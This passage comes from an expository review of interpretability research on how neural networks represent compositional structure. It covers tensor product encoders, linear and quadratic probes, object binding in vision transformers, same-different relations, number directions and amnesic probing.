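The model's predictions therefore depend on the directions that both kinds of probe found. But since the two methods worked equally well, the interventions give no reason to prefer squares and colours to 192 separate directions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear directions can be factored into shared parts, and they ask whether this is true of other known directions. They do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or stores squares and colours separately.

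In a transformer trained to multiply long numbers, the activations form a cluster for each digit. A linear probe can tell the clusters apart but can miss that they are arranged as a pentagonal prism, which reflects whether each digit is odd or even and its remainder after division by five.

### Rebuilding activations from parts

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, by building activation vectors from hypothetical parts and checking whether the network can use them. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2019 and tested it on recurrent networks. In 2020, Paul Soulos and colleagues developed a version that finds its own roles. They also used the fitted parts to edit one element of a representation at a time. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by McCoy, Soulos, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky, extends the method to large language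 models. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the network and save its activation vectors.
2. Describe each input as a set of fillers and roles, such as the letter Q in first place.
3. Train the filler vectors, the role vectors, a matrix W and an offset b so that W vec(T) + b is as close as possible to the network's own vector.
4. Put the rebuilt vector in place of the original and see whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

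The choice of roles in the second step is a hypothesis that can be wrong. McCoy and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters and compared several sets of roles. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks gave the correct output from the rebuilt vectors at least 99.98% of the time. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, as did giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a plain sum. A plain sum was enough for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

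More roles do not guarantee a better fit. One set defined each letter's role by the letters on either side of it, which gave 729 roles instead of the 21 positions. It fitted worse despite having many more trainable weights.

For seven language models, McCoy and colleagues reconstructed the activation vector of the full stop at the end of a sentence, where information about the whole sentence can accumulate. In sentences with varied structures, codes based on each word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, fitted these vectors much better than codes based on grammatical roles such as subject and object. The vectors may therefore mainly encode word order.

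McCoy and colleagues also tested the rebuilt vectors inside one model, GPT-OSS-20b, instead of with a separately trained decoder. At every layer, they substituted the rebuilt vectors for the model's own in the part of the prompt that varied, then let the model finish the task. The six tasks covered arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and each had its own roles. The substitution lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points. The researchers also made 31 types of edits, such as moving "clever" from the object of a sentence to its subject. On average, the output changed as intended 90.3% of the time.

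### Four methods from one equation

Zhang and McCoy used the same kind of model, called a tensor product encoder, to explain why several popular methods for studying activations work. They first fitted it to six recurrent networks, each of which copied or reversed sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Substitution accuracy, which is how often a network gives the right output when the encoder's vector replaces its own, averaged 99.97%. R², the share of the variance in the activations that the encoder explains, averaged 0.94.

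They then used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, but between 0.64 and 0.74 for the full-stop vectors of three language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the lower values arise because those vectors were not trained to represent whole sentences. Interactions between words could also contribute. Every sentence has the same template, so the vector depends only on its three words. If the encoder fitted each word's contribution as well as possible, the unexplained 26–36% of the variance must come from combinations of words whose effects do not simply add up.

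The encoder gives a linear probe without any further training of the probe's weights. Starting from h = W vec(T) + b, the derivation has three steps:

1. Undo the matrix W: vec(T) ≈ W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W.
2. Unbind role j: f̂ⱼ = Tuⱼ, where uⱼ is its unbinding vector.
3. Compare the result with every known filler: scores = F f̂ⱼ, where F has one row for each filler vector.

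Each step is linear apart from the constant offset, so they combine into an ordinary linear probe:

scores = W_probe h + b_probe

W_probe = F(uⱼᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺ and b_probe = −W_probe b

The matrix uⱼᵀ ⊗ I performs the unbinding on the written-out list vec(T).

In the encoders for the recurrent networks, T has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, while the smaller activation vectors have only 256. This doesn't rule out inverting W, because T varies within a space of at most 120 dimensions (20 possible tokens in each of six positions). Zhang and McCoy still had to add a term that dampens unreliable directions, and they set its strength using activations for known inputs. They have no full explanation for why the inversion works.

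The constructed probes often came close to the trained ones, although not always:

| Network and what the probe predicts | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, reversing: first token | 100% | 98.7% |
| GRU, reversing: first token | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| LSTM, reversing: first token | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| ModernBERT: subject of the sentence | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| EmbeddingGemma: subject of the sentence | 99.8% | 100% |

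GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with additional mechanisms that control what they store, and the last two rows are embedding models.

Zhang and McCoy derived three other methods from the same equation. One is solving analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. For sequences, an example is

h(2, 1, 7) − h(3, 1, 0) + h(3, 5, 0) ≈ h(2, 5, 7)

The second and third sequences differ only in the middle token, so everything else cancels out, leaving W vec((f₅ − f₁)r₂ᵀ), which replaces 1 with 5 in the second position. With the recurrent networks' own vectors, the closest match was the correct sequence in 99.2% of cases. Differences calculated from the encoder worked at least as well across the sequences and sentences.

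They also built sparse autoencoders with one feature for each word in each role, such as "actor as subject". The autoencoders reconstructed the activations with an average R² of 0.96. In every model, an average feature had at least a 94.9% chance of being more active for a sentence that contained its word in its role than for one that didn't.

The last method was activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one computed for a different input. Zhang and McCoy gave language models a sentence such as "the actor will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the", and patched in activations from the same prompt with "linguist" instead of "actor". They then repeated the experiment, using the encoder to calculate the difference between the two activations. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the two procedures correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three models.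 This is strong evidence that the encoder predicts the differences that matter for the answer, although the encoder leaves a quarter or more of the variance at the final full stop unexplained.

### A sum that linear probes cannot read

The low scores for the GRU and LSTM in the table are surprising because both networks reverse every test sequence correctly. Their activations must contain the first token, but linear probes often fail to decode it. For the GRU, probe accuracy rises from 58.7% for the first token, which the network outputs last, to 100% for the last token, which it outputs first. Yet the rebuilt vectors led to correct sequences more than 99.9% of the time in both networks.

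A code can be a sum of bound parts and still be unreadable to a linear probe. Suppose each of three tokens is either 1 or −1, and a network stores them in a single number:

h = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃

The sign of h always gives the last token, x₃, but the best single threshold identifies x₂ only 75% of the time and x₁ only 62.5% of the time. The network can still recover all three tokens if it reads x₃ first, subtracts 4x₃, reads x₂ from the sign of the remainder, and then subtracts 2x₂ to get x₁. h is a tensor product with the roles 1, 2 and 4. Since these roles are multiples of one another, they have no unbinding vectors.

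In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported non-linear codes for sequences in recurrent networks, and the concentric shells mentioned earlier are an example of such a code. Zhang and McCoy do not show that their GRUs and LSTMs use one, but it would explain why the encoder could fit these networks while even the probes derived from the encoder had low accuracy. Non-linear codes also show that a linear probe can score low even when the code is made of reusable parts.

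### Would unrelated features fit as well?

The fits could also be good for another reason. A network might have a separate, unrelated vector for each word in each role, such as one for "actor as subject" and another for "actor as object", and add them up. A tensor product encoder could fit this code perfectly if its filler and role vectors were long enough. For the sentences, Zhang and McCoy used filler vectors of 128 or 256 numbers for 82 words, and role vectors of 4 numbers for three roles. At these lengths, the filler vectors can all be linearly independent, and so can the role vectors. If they are, W can map each of the 159 word-role combinations in the sentences to any vector. The full-size probe for Othello has the same problem.

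The four derived methods do not rule out this explanation. An analogy works whenever the vector for a word in a role stays the same across sentences, because the vectors for the other words cancel out whether or not they share parts. Patching depends on the same property. Linear probes can also read unrelated vectors, and the constructed autoencoders have a separate feature for every combination of word and role. Zhang and McCoy point out that their constructed probes use the same filler vectors for every role, and suggest that the network may do so too. But because the vectors are so long, sharing them does not meaningfully restrict the probes. The fits do show that the activations are close to a sum with one part per role, especially in the embedding models.

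They also don't show that the roles are grammatical. The researchers chose the roles by hand, and in sentences built from a fixed template, the subject is always the second word, so an encoder with a role called "subject" would fit as well as one with a role called "second word". The result for sentences with varied structures suggests that, at least for full stops, position is often the better description.

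As in the earlier comparison of three codes, combinations held out of the encoder's training data are a better test of shared parts. In an appendix, Zhang and McCoy held out one token for each position, such as 2 in first place, and tested the encoder on 5,000 sequences with at least one held-out combination. The network had seen these combinations in its own training, so the test concerns how it represents them rather than whether it can handle new ones.

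Substitution accuracy averaged 94%. It was perfect for the simple recurrent networks and about 95–96% for the LSTMs, while the GRUs reached 91% for reversing and 82% for copying. Zhang and McCoy did not calculate how well an encoder would do on a code with no shared parts, so it is hard to judge how good these results are.

McCoy and colleagues provide a strict baseline, which assumes that the encoder correctly identifies the tokens present but places those in held-out combinations at random. With n such tokens, the probability of placing them all correctly is 1/n!, which is about 17% for three tokens but 100% for one, because only one place is left. If Zhang and McCoy's sequences were otherwise random, about 88% of them had just one held-out combination, so under this baseline they cannot distinguish shared parts from unrelated ones. The baseline is generous, though, because with truly unrelated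 vectors the encoder would have no reason to produce a vector that the network recognises as the right token.

For sentences, Zhang and McCoy held out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, and tested only the embedding models. R² averaged 0.95 for sentences with held-out combinations and 0.97 for the rest. There was no baseline here either, but we can roughly estimate one. If the subject, verb and object contributed equally to the variance, an encoder that had no information about one of them would have an R² of about 0.67. The 0.95 is far higher, which is good evidence that these models' vectors for a noun as subject and as object are related.

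This test did not include language models, but McCoy and colleagues ran a similar one on their seven models. They used full stops after lists of five words and after sentences with two clauses. The rebuilt vectors worked for held-out combinations at a rate well above the 1/n! baseline. In networks whose code the researchers had designed, the method generalised when the code combined roles and fillers systematically and failed when it didn't. The method is therefore unlikely to find shared parts where there are none.

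Together, these tests are strong evidence against a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of word and role, at least in the cases they cover. They do not show that the code is a tensor product, because the closely related scheme with a separate matrix for each role would also pass. The test sentences also had limited variety. Zhang and McCoy's held-out nouns were all occupations, like those in the training sentences, so the encoder only had to generalise to similar words.

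### Combinations that are not purely linear

Research on how language models retrieve facts suggests that similarity can matter a lot. In 2024, Evan Hernandez and colleagues studied how a model gets from "banana" to "yellow" when asked for a colour. For each relation, such as colour, they looked for a single linear function from the subject's activation vector to the answer's. According to The Decoder's *Researchers discover a surprisingly simple retrieval mechanism in LLMs*, these functions retrieved the right answer about 60% of the time. The researchers found no such function for some facts that the model clearly knew.

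In *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear* (2024), Michael McCoy (not the McCoy of the tensor product studies) and Anna Leshinskaya report two systematic patterns in these failures in the language model GPT-J. Linear functions generalised better from facts that the model retrieved accurately than from facts it retrieved incorrectly or with low confidence, and better between things with similar meanings. For example, a colour function fitted to bananas should work better for lemons than for fire engines.

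A fully general rule for combining parts should not depend on which parts it combines. The second pattern therefore suggests that, in this task, GPT-J's rule depends at least partly on the content. McCoy and Leshinskaya compare this with people's judgments of adjectives, which also depend on the noun in ways that simple addition cannot capture. But their finding concerns facts the model learned in training, and the model may use a more general code to keep track of who did what in a sentence. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) also cites evidence that the linearity of a relation varies with the model, the layer and the wording.

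If activations contain products of features, sparse autoencoders need a way to represent them. *PolySAE* (2026) adds product terms to the decoder. In a simplified form, with only pairs of features, the reconstruction is

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ zᵢzⱼeᵢⱼ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and eᵢⱼ is what the decoder adds when features i and j are active together. Learning a separate vector for every pair would take far too many weights, so the decoder builds the product terms from a small number of shared directions. The encoder remains linear. In principle, the product terms would let an autoencoder represent "inspiring architecture" with a feature for "inspiring", a feature for "architecture" and an interaction between them, instead of a separate feature for the combination.

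Adding product terms to the decoder would not by itself distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. If the autoencoder's only active features are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", each has the same strength in both scenes. Every product of two features is then also the same, so the decoder produces the same vector for both. To tell the scenes apart, the autoencoder needs features that already record something about the arrangement, such as "red on the left", or a separate set of features for each object. Researchers would therefore still have to find the right roles.

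## Probing for objects, relations and number in vision models

The obvious roles in a picture are the objects, but a vision transformer receives a grid of square patches, and a large object covers many of them. To treat the object as one thing, the network needs some record of which patches belong together. Belonging together is a relation between two patches, not an attribute of either one, so looking for it requires a different kind of probe.

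### A probe that takes two patches

A probe that reads a single patch cannot answer the question, because the answer depends on the other patch. A patch on a dog's ear belongs with a patch on its tail but not with one on the sofa. A linear probe that reads both patches fails too. Its score for patches x and y is

s(x, y) = u · x + v · y + b

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are patches on the dog, and c₁ and c₂ are patches on the sofa. Whatever the weights u and v,

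s(a₁, a₂) + s(c₁, c₂) = s(a₁, c₂) + s(c₁, a₂)

because both sides contain the same terms. If the two same-object pairs on the left have positive scores, the two pairs on the right cannot both have negative ones. The probe therefore gets at least one of the four wrong.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used a quadratic probe, which multiplies activations from the two patches together:

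P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

W₁ reduces one patch's activation vector to a short list of k numbers, and W₂ does the same for the other patch. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Each row of W₂ is either the same as the corresponding row of W₁ or its negative, so swapping the patches doesn't change the result. If k is 1, and the number is 1 for patches on the dog and −1 for patches on the sofa, the product is 1 for two patches of the same object and −1 otherwise.

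The pairwise probe would still work if the dog had −1 and the sofa had 1 in the next picture. A single-attribute probe could not use these numbers, because they have no fixed meaning. Pairwise probes can therefore detect the arbitrary tags described earlier. Attention heads compare tokens in a similar way, so a later layer could in principle read the same signal.

This flexibility is also a drawback, because a pairwise probe can compute a comparison that the network never computes. If each colour has its own direction, at right angles to the others, the dot product of two patch representations shows whether their colours match, even if the network stores only the colours. The probe can compare positions in a similar way. Two patches of one object are usually close together and often look alike, so a probe could identify many same-object pairs even if the network doesn't represent objects.

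### The signal in pretrained models

Li and colleagues trained their probes on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with object outlines marked. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. They compared public models trained on different tasks. DINOv2 models are trained to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture, CLIP to match pictures with captions, a masked autoencoder (MAE) to fill in hidden patches, and the supervised model to name the main object in a photograph.

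| Model | Highest accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" | Depth of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 points | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 points | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 points | 0.77 |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 11.6 points | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 points | 0.65 |
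| MAE | 76.3% | 3.7 points | 0.13 |

The probe for DINOv2-Large makes about 64% fewer errors than a baseline that always gives the same answer, while the probe for MAE makes only about 14% fewer. Li and colleagues conclude that models acquire object binding through particular training objectives, not from the architecture alone.

Li and colleagues also tried probes that first assign each patch to an object class, such as "car", and then compare the two classes. These did worse than the quadratic probe, and they interpret this result as evidence that the model distinguishes individual objects of the same class. But the quadratic probe can also compare positions, which could account for some of its advantage.

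One test picture showed two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe increasingly separated the individual cars, but in later layers it tended to group all the cars together. In another picture, with four copies of one car, Li and colleagues subtracted the activations of each patch on the first car from those of the matching patches on the others. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, along three directions. They conclude that the same-object signal occupies a low-dimensional subspace. However, the copies also differ in position, and this method cannot separate information about the object from information about its position.

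To test whether the signal matters, they used the probe to extract a binding component from every patch and shuffled these components within each picture. They then retrained the output stages that mark regions. The average overlap between the predicted and true regions, the usual score for this task, fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for classes of object and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average binding component of its object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0%, while the score for classes fell slightly.

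The larger effect on individual objects is consistent with the component carrying binding, but shuffling also scrambles anything else in that component, including position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish a causal relationship between object binding and performance on downstream tasks. The probe's scores also correlated only modestly with the model's attention weights, at 0.16 and 0.20 in the two middle layers they show.

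### Objects or neighbourhoods

Two random patches from the same object are usually near each other, so a high average accuracy could hide failures on distant pairs. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability that the probe gives to "same object" changes with distance. For two patches of the same object, it roughly followed

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

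where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the floor at which it levels off. In DINOv3-Large, a successor to DINOv2, the probability for objects of at least 64 patches fell from 0.74 for the nearest pairs to 0.50 for the most distant. Smaller objects had nearly the same curve, so the decline depends on distance more than on size. Singal found a similar decline in CLIP and on a second set of photographs, COCO, where the floor was about 0.43.

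The probe did worse on large objects, which contain more distant pairs of patches. It recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in those of 64 or more. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. This gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size, and was about twice as large as the gap for a simple measure of similarity between activations. The probe grouped parts with their wholes. For example, it grouped a mug's handle with the mug as often as it grouped two patches of the mug. Occluded objects seemed to bind better than others, but the difference disappeared once Singal matched the objects for size.

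Singal concludes that binding is local spatial coherence plus a weaker signal that follows object class. The grouping of parts doesn't help to decide this, since a handle belongs to its mug. The decline with distance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Singal's probes learned from pairs in which distance was a useful clue. Suppose that 4 out of 5 nearby training pairs come from the same object, but only 1 in 5 distant pairs do, and that for every same-object pair the activations contain evidence that triples the odds of "same object". A probe combining both clues gives odds of 12 to 1 for a nearby same-object pair, a probability of 0.92, and 3 to 4 for a distant one, a probability of 0.43. The probability declines with distance even though the evidence in the activations is equally strong for both pairs.

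Singal, an independent researcher and the paper's sole author, found the decline with three types of probe and therefore attributes it to the model's activations. But all three learned from pairs with the same bias, so they could all have learned to use distance. The floor is also hard to interpret without the probabilities for different-object pairs at the same distance, and the comparison between models used only one layer and one probe per model. The same-class gap is more convincing because it remained after matching.

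A better control is to compare pairs of patches whose distance gives no clue to whether they belong to the same object. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) does this with pictures that contain several objects of the same category, such as two zebras. If two patches on one zebra are three columns and one row apart, the test includes equally many pairs with the same offset that span two zebras. The paper measures success by AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. On COCO, distance alone reached 0.79 before the offsets were matched and fell to chance afterwards.

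They trained no probe, and instead used comparisons that the models already make. An attention head multiplies the activation vector h of each patch by one matrix to produce a query and by another to produce a key. The score that determines how much patch i takes from patch j is

qᵢ · kⱼ = hᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K hⱼ

An attention head's comparison of queries and keys has the same form as the quadratic probe, but its weights come from the model's own training. In eight vision transformers, the best of these comparisons scored between 0.62 and 0.81 on held-out pictures, while plain similarity between activation vectors scored only 0.55–0.63. The information must be in those vectors, since the head computes its queries and keys from them, but plain similarity gives it little weight.

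Patches of one object also tended to take information from the same region of the picture. Sabri and colleagues define a patch's address as the average position it attends to. In one head of DINOv2, the address distinguished two body parts of one person from the same two parts of different people with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the similarity of activation vectors. When they pasted identical zebras into a picture, each copy had its own address, and when they moved one copy, its address moved too.

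This rules out proximity and appearance as full explanations for the signal in these heads. It doesn't show that the heads represent objects independently of space, because an object's address is a location. The result resembles Treisman's view that location ties an object's features together. The record would be an object file in the full sense only if it also persisted as the object moved, which still images can't test.

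Even when the offset is matched, a network could still use a spatial cue, following unbroken surfaces and outlines without any further representation of the object. Two patches on different zebras have the edge of a zebra between them, while two patches on the same zebra often do not. A stricter test would compare patches of one animal on either side of a tree trunk with patches of two animals at the same offset. Li and colleagues show only one example of their probe connecting separated parts of the same animal, a picture of a deer. Singal's occlusion result covers whole occluded objects, not specifically pairs of patches on opposite sides of an obstacle.

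There is evidence that models follow outlines. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained quadratic probes on pictures of two identical blobs close together. They then tested the probes on intact blobs and on versions with the patches rotated or shuffled within each blob. Across seven models, the highest accuracy was 90–99% for intact blobs and 81–87% for scrambled ones, where chance was about 50%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probes were not trained on scrambled pictures. But certain attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, also attended more to a neighbouring patch when it continued the outline. Disabling five of these heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones, a result Tartaglini and Lepori call somewhat preliminary.

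Results for MAE differ across these studies. It had the weakest signal in Li and colleagues' comparison, and Singal's probe was close to chance on it, with an AUC of 0.54. Yet it had the highest accuracy on the intact blobs, 99.0%, and its best attention head reached an AUC of 0.81 on the matched pairs, level with DINOv3. One likely reason is that different objects in ordinary photographs usually belong to different classes, which gives an advantage to models that represent classes well. Identical blobs and matched zebras remove that advantage. Li and colleagues also resized their pictures so that every model processed 1,369 patches per picture, as DINOv2 did, while Sabri and colleagues used 196, and MAE may have performed worse on the larger grid. MAE's low score in Li and colleagues' comparison is therefore poor evidence that it lacks object binding.

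### Same and different

Sameness is a more abstract relation, since it can hold between two red squares or two green stars. For years researchers doubted that vision networks could learn it in a general form. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, in which convolutional networks, an older type of vision network, did well on tasks similar to their training data but much worse on tasks that looked different. The 2025 paper reports that such networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, which is training on many tasks to make new ones easier to learn.

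In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of vision transformers they had fine-tuned on two tasks that involved comparing objects. The simpler task was to determine whether two objects had the same colour and shape. The harder one, called relational match-to-sample, was to determine whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. The pairs matched if the objects were identical within both pairs or non-identical within both. The models based on CLIP and DINOv2 were at least 97% accurate on new pictures.

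The CLIP model processed the pictures in two stages, which Lepori and colleagues call perceptual and relational. In the first few of its 12 layers, patches attended mainly to other patches of the same object. Interventions that transferred either colour or shape from another picture left the other property unchanged, which suggested that these layers stored the two separately. Around layers 5 and 6, attention shifted to the other object in the pair and then, in the harder task, to the other pair.

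To find out how abstract the comparison was, the researchers replaced the colours or shapes of both objects with artificial vectors. When both objects were given the same vector, the model should have answered "same". The test worked best with sums of vectors for real objects and to some extent with averages of them, but not with random vectors. The comparison therefore does not depend on memorising particular objects, but it is not a general test of whether two vectors are equal.

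For the harder task, a linear probe could read from a pair's activations whether its objects were the same. This is better evidence than a quadratic probe would give because, by the argument about four pairs, no linear probe could work this out from separate records of the two objects. The network must therefore have already combined information about them. The probe's accuracy peaked at layer 5 and stayed high in later layers. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to the activations for a pair of identical objects reliably changed the model's answer at layer 5. The effect dropped sharply at later layers, even though their activations still contained the relation.

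Two-stage processing did not appear in a DINO model trained on the harder task or in a model that learned the simpler task from scratch. Models trained from scratch on the harder task stayed at chance. When Lepori and colleagues added training penalties that encouraged separate codes for colour and shape and two-stage attention, accuracy rose to 94.1%, though only to 77.4% for combinations of colour and shape held out of training. Neither penalty was enough alone. Models with more separable colour and shape codes also generalised better, but this is a correlation across a handful of models.

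More recent work tests models that take both pictures and text, without training them for the task. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) used a version of relational match-to-sample from child psychology. The model sees two sample pictures with the same invented name. One might show a small, a large and a small circle, and the other might show triangles in the same size pattern. The model then chooses which of two new pictures has that name. One repeats the size pattern with new objects, and the other reuses objects from the samples in a different pattern. Both choices are reasonable, so the task measures preference rather than accuracy. Larger models generally preferred the picture with the same pattern, much as older children do.

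Minegishi and colleagues compared the activations for the four pictures in each layer. The samples were more similar to the picture that shared their objects in early layers, and to the one that shared their pattern in later layers. The change came earlier and more sharply in larger models. Lampinen and colleagues showed that similarity analysis can exaggerate features that account for much of the variance, so this result alone would be weak evidence that both codes affect the answer. But replacing the output of single attention heads also shifted the choice. In each model, one head had the largest effect towards the objects and another had the largest effect towards the pattern. Disabling the heads for patterns reduced performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, more than disabling random heads did.

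Lepori and colleagues describe a network that first represents the objects and then compares them. Minegishi and colleagues describe two competing processes that are active at once. The two accounts are compatible, because a network needs to represent objects to compare them, and those representations can also pull the answer towards the picture that reuses the objects. When models reasoned in words before answering, they reached the pattern-based answer without relying on the pattern heads, so the mechanism may change with the prompt.

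### Whether three is always the same three

Number is a property of a group of objects, so representing it also requires more than recording each object's attributes. A network with a reusable part for "three" should use that part for both three dots and three raised fingers. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this in 46 vision models in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They used pictures of dots, photographs of hands, computer-generated scenes of solid objects (which they call spheres) and handwritten digits, with 100 pictures of each kind for each number.

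They looked for the direction in which activations move when two becomes three. A photograph with two raised fingers has no exact counterpart with three, so they paired the pictures in a way that made the total distance between paired activations as small as possible. For each pair k, they calculated the difference

Δₖ = h(three) − h(two)

and compared it with the average difference v₋ₖ of all the other pairs of the same kind. Their measure, called direction consistency, is the average of cos(Δₖ, v₋ₖ). It is 1 if all the differences point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. To test whether a direction carries over, they took the average difference from one kind of picture and compared it with the individual differences from another. They counted a direction as present if its score was significantly higher than for randomly chosen pairs of pictures.

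Every model had a consistent direction from two to three within every kind of picture, but the direction carried over between kinds in only 46.9% of tests. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. In a supervised model, 8 of the 12 comparisons between kinds were no better than random, while in a CLIP model all 12 were significant. The table below gives the results for a model from the SigLIP family, which also learns from pictures and captions.

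| Direction taken from | Tested on dots | Tested on fingers | Tested on digits | Tested on spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Fingers | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Digits | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Spheres | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

These values understate how similar the directions are, because individual differences vary even within one kind of picture. The differences for spheres, for example, have an average cosine of only 0.77 with their own direction. Dividing by this within-kind cosine gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the average directions. For dots and spheres the estimate is 0.54 / 0.77, or about 0.7, so the two directions are fairly similar. For dots and digits it is 0.17 / 0.65, or about 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The model can therefore represent "three" quite differently in two kinds of picture even when the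 result is significant.

The weak link between dots and digits is unsurprising, because nothing in the shape of a handwritten 3 connects it with a group of three things. Captions may provide that connection, which would help explain why CLIP and SigLIP did better than the supervised model, although the study did not test this. The stronger link between dots and spheres could reflect covered area rather than number. Three things usually cover more of a picture than two, and a direction for covered area would carry over from dots to spheres but not to digits.

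Concepts whose visual signs stay the same carried over much better. The direction from dog to horse carried over in 99.3% of tests across photographs, sketches and other styles, and the direction from young to old in 94.6% of tests across faces and hands. For all ten concepts in the study, models with more consistent directions within each kind of picture tended to have directions that carried over more. In those models, the direction from one kind of picture was also a better probe for another. To use it as a probe, Sonthalia and colleagues first had to find the midpoint between the two classes in the new kind of picture, using five examples of each.

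A probe trained and tested on one kind of picture would have missed all this, since it could succeed in every model. But separate directions don't prove that a network has no common code for number, because the study examined only each model's final output and looked only for linear directions. The study also tested only the step from two to three, so it can't show whether numbers lie along a line with increasing overlap, as the analogue magnitude theory from core knowledge research would predict.

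### From a decoded relation to a structure

In an image of two zebras, an attribute probe can detect "zebra" in every patch that covers either animal without showing whether the network represents them as separate animals. A test on pairs of patches can show this if the researcher matches the same-animal and different-animal pairs for category and for the offset between patches.

Grouping patches is different from binding features. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may contain information about which patches belong together without containing information about which colours and shapes do. For example, an object's patches could share a tag even if the network cannot combine the colour represented in some of them with the shape represented in others. Testing for binding requires a probe for whole objects, like the "red square" probe discussed earlier.

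"Same object" and "same colour" are also symmetric relations, so swapping the two items changes nothing. Many relations that matter for the search for primitives are not symmetric. For example, a cup on a spoon is different from a spoon on a cup. Li and colleagues' quadratic probe gives both orders the same score by design. A probe for "x is on y" needs weights that treat its two inputs differently, and it must be tested on pictures that show the same two objects in both arrangements. Even then, a probe trained separately for each relation would not show whether the network uses the same vector for a cup on top as for a cup underneath.

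## Interventions on attributes and bindings

To find out whether a network's output depends on the information a probe reads, researchers change the activations while the network runs and compare the new output with the original. They can test bindings the same way. If a network stores which parts belong together separately from the parts themselves, changing that stored information should rearrange the pairs without changing the parts.

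### Why a network carries information it does not use

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and h₂ for shape (1 for a square, −1 for a circle), and the rest of the network computes

y = 3h₁ + 0h₂

Probes can decode both attributes without error. But reversing the sign of h₁ changes y from 3 to −3, while reversing the sign of h₂ leaves y unchanged.

A network can have activations like h₂ for ordinary reasons. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the activation vector instead of replacing it, so information from the input stays there until some layer removes it. A network may also compute an attribute for a purpose unrelated to the task a researcher is testing. Information can also remain after the network has used it, as the "same" or "different" signal did in the late layers of Lepori and colleagues' vision transformers.

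An intervention that changes nothing isn't conclusive either. If a network has two copies of an attribute and later layers can use whichever remains, erasing one may have no effect.

### Erasing an attribute

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, in which researchers remove an attribute from the activations and measure how much worse the network performs. It has five steps:

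1. Train a linear probe for the attribute. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove the part of every activation vector that lies along w: h′ = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Let the rest of the network run on the changed vectors and measure its performance.
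5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare.

The third step is necessary because a network can spread an attribute over many directions. The fifth step is necessary because removing anything, even at random, tends to worsen the output.

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. Erasing information about words' parts of speech lowered its accuracy much more than erasing random directions did. Erasing information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect, although a probe could predict these boundaries well. Across attributes, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much the model relied on the attribute.

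The method has the same limitations as the probes it uses. In the earlier example of a network that records only colour, erasing the direction of the probe for "square" would erase colour. If the network then did worse, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been using shape. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so it could miss a position stored in concentric shells even if the network needs it.

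### Replacing an activation

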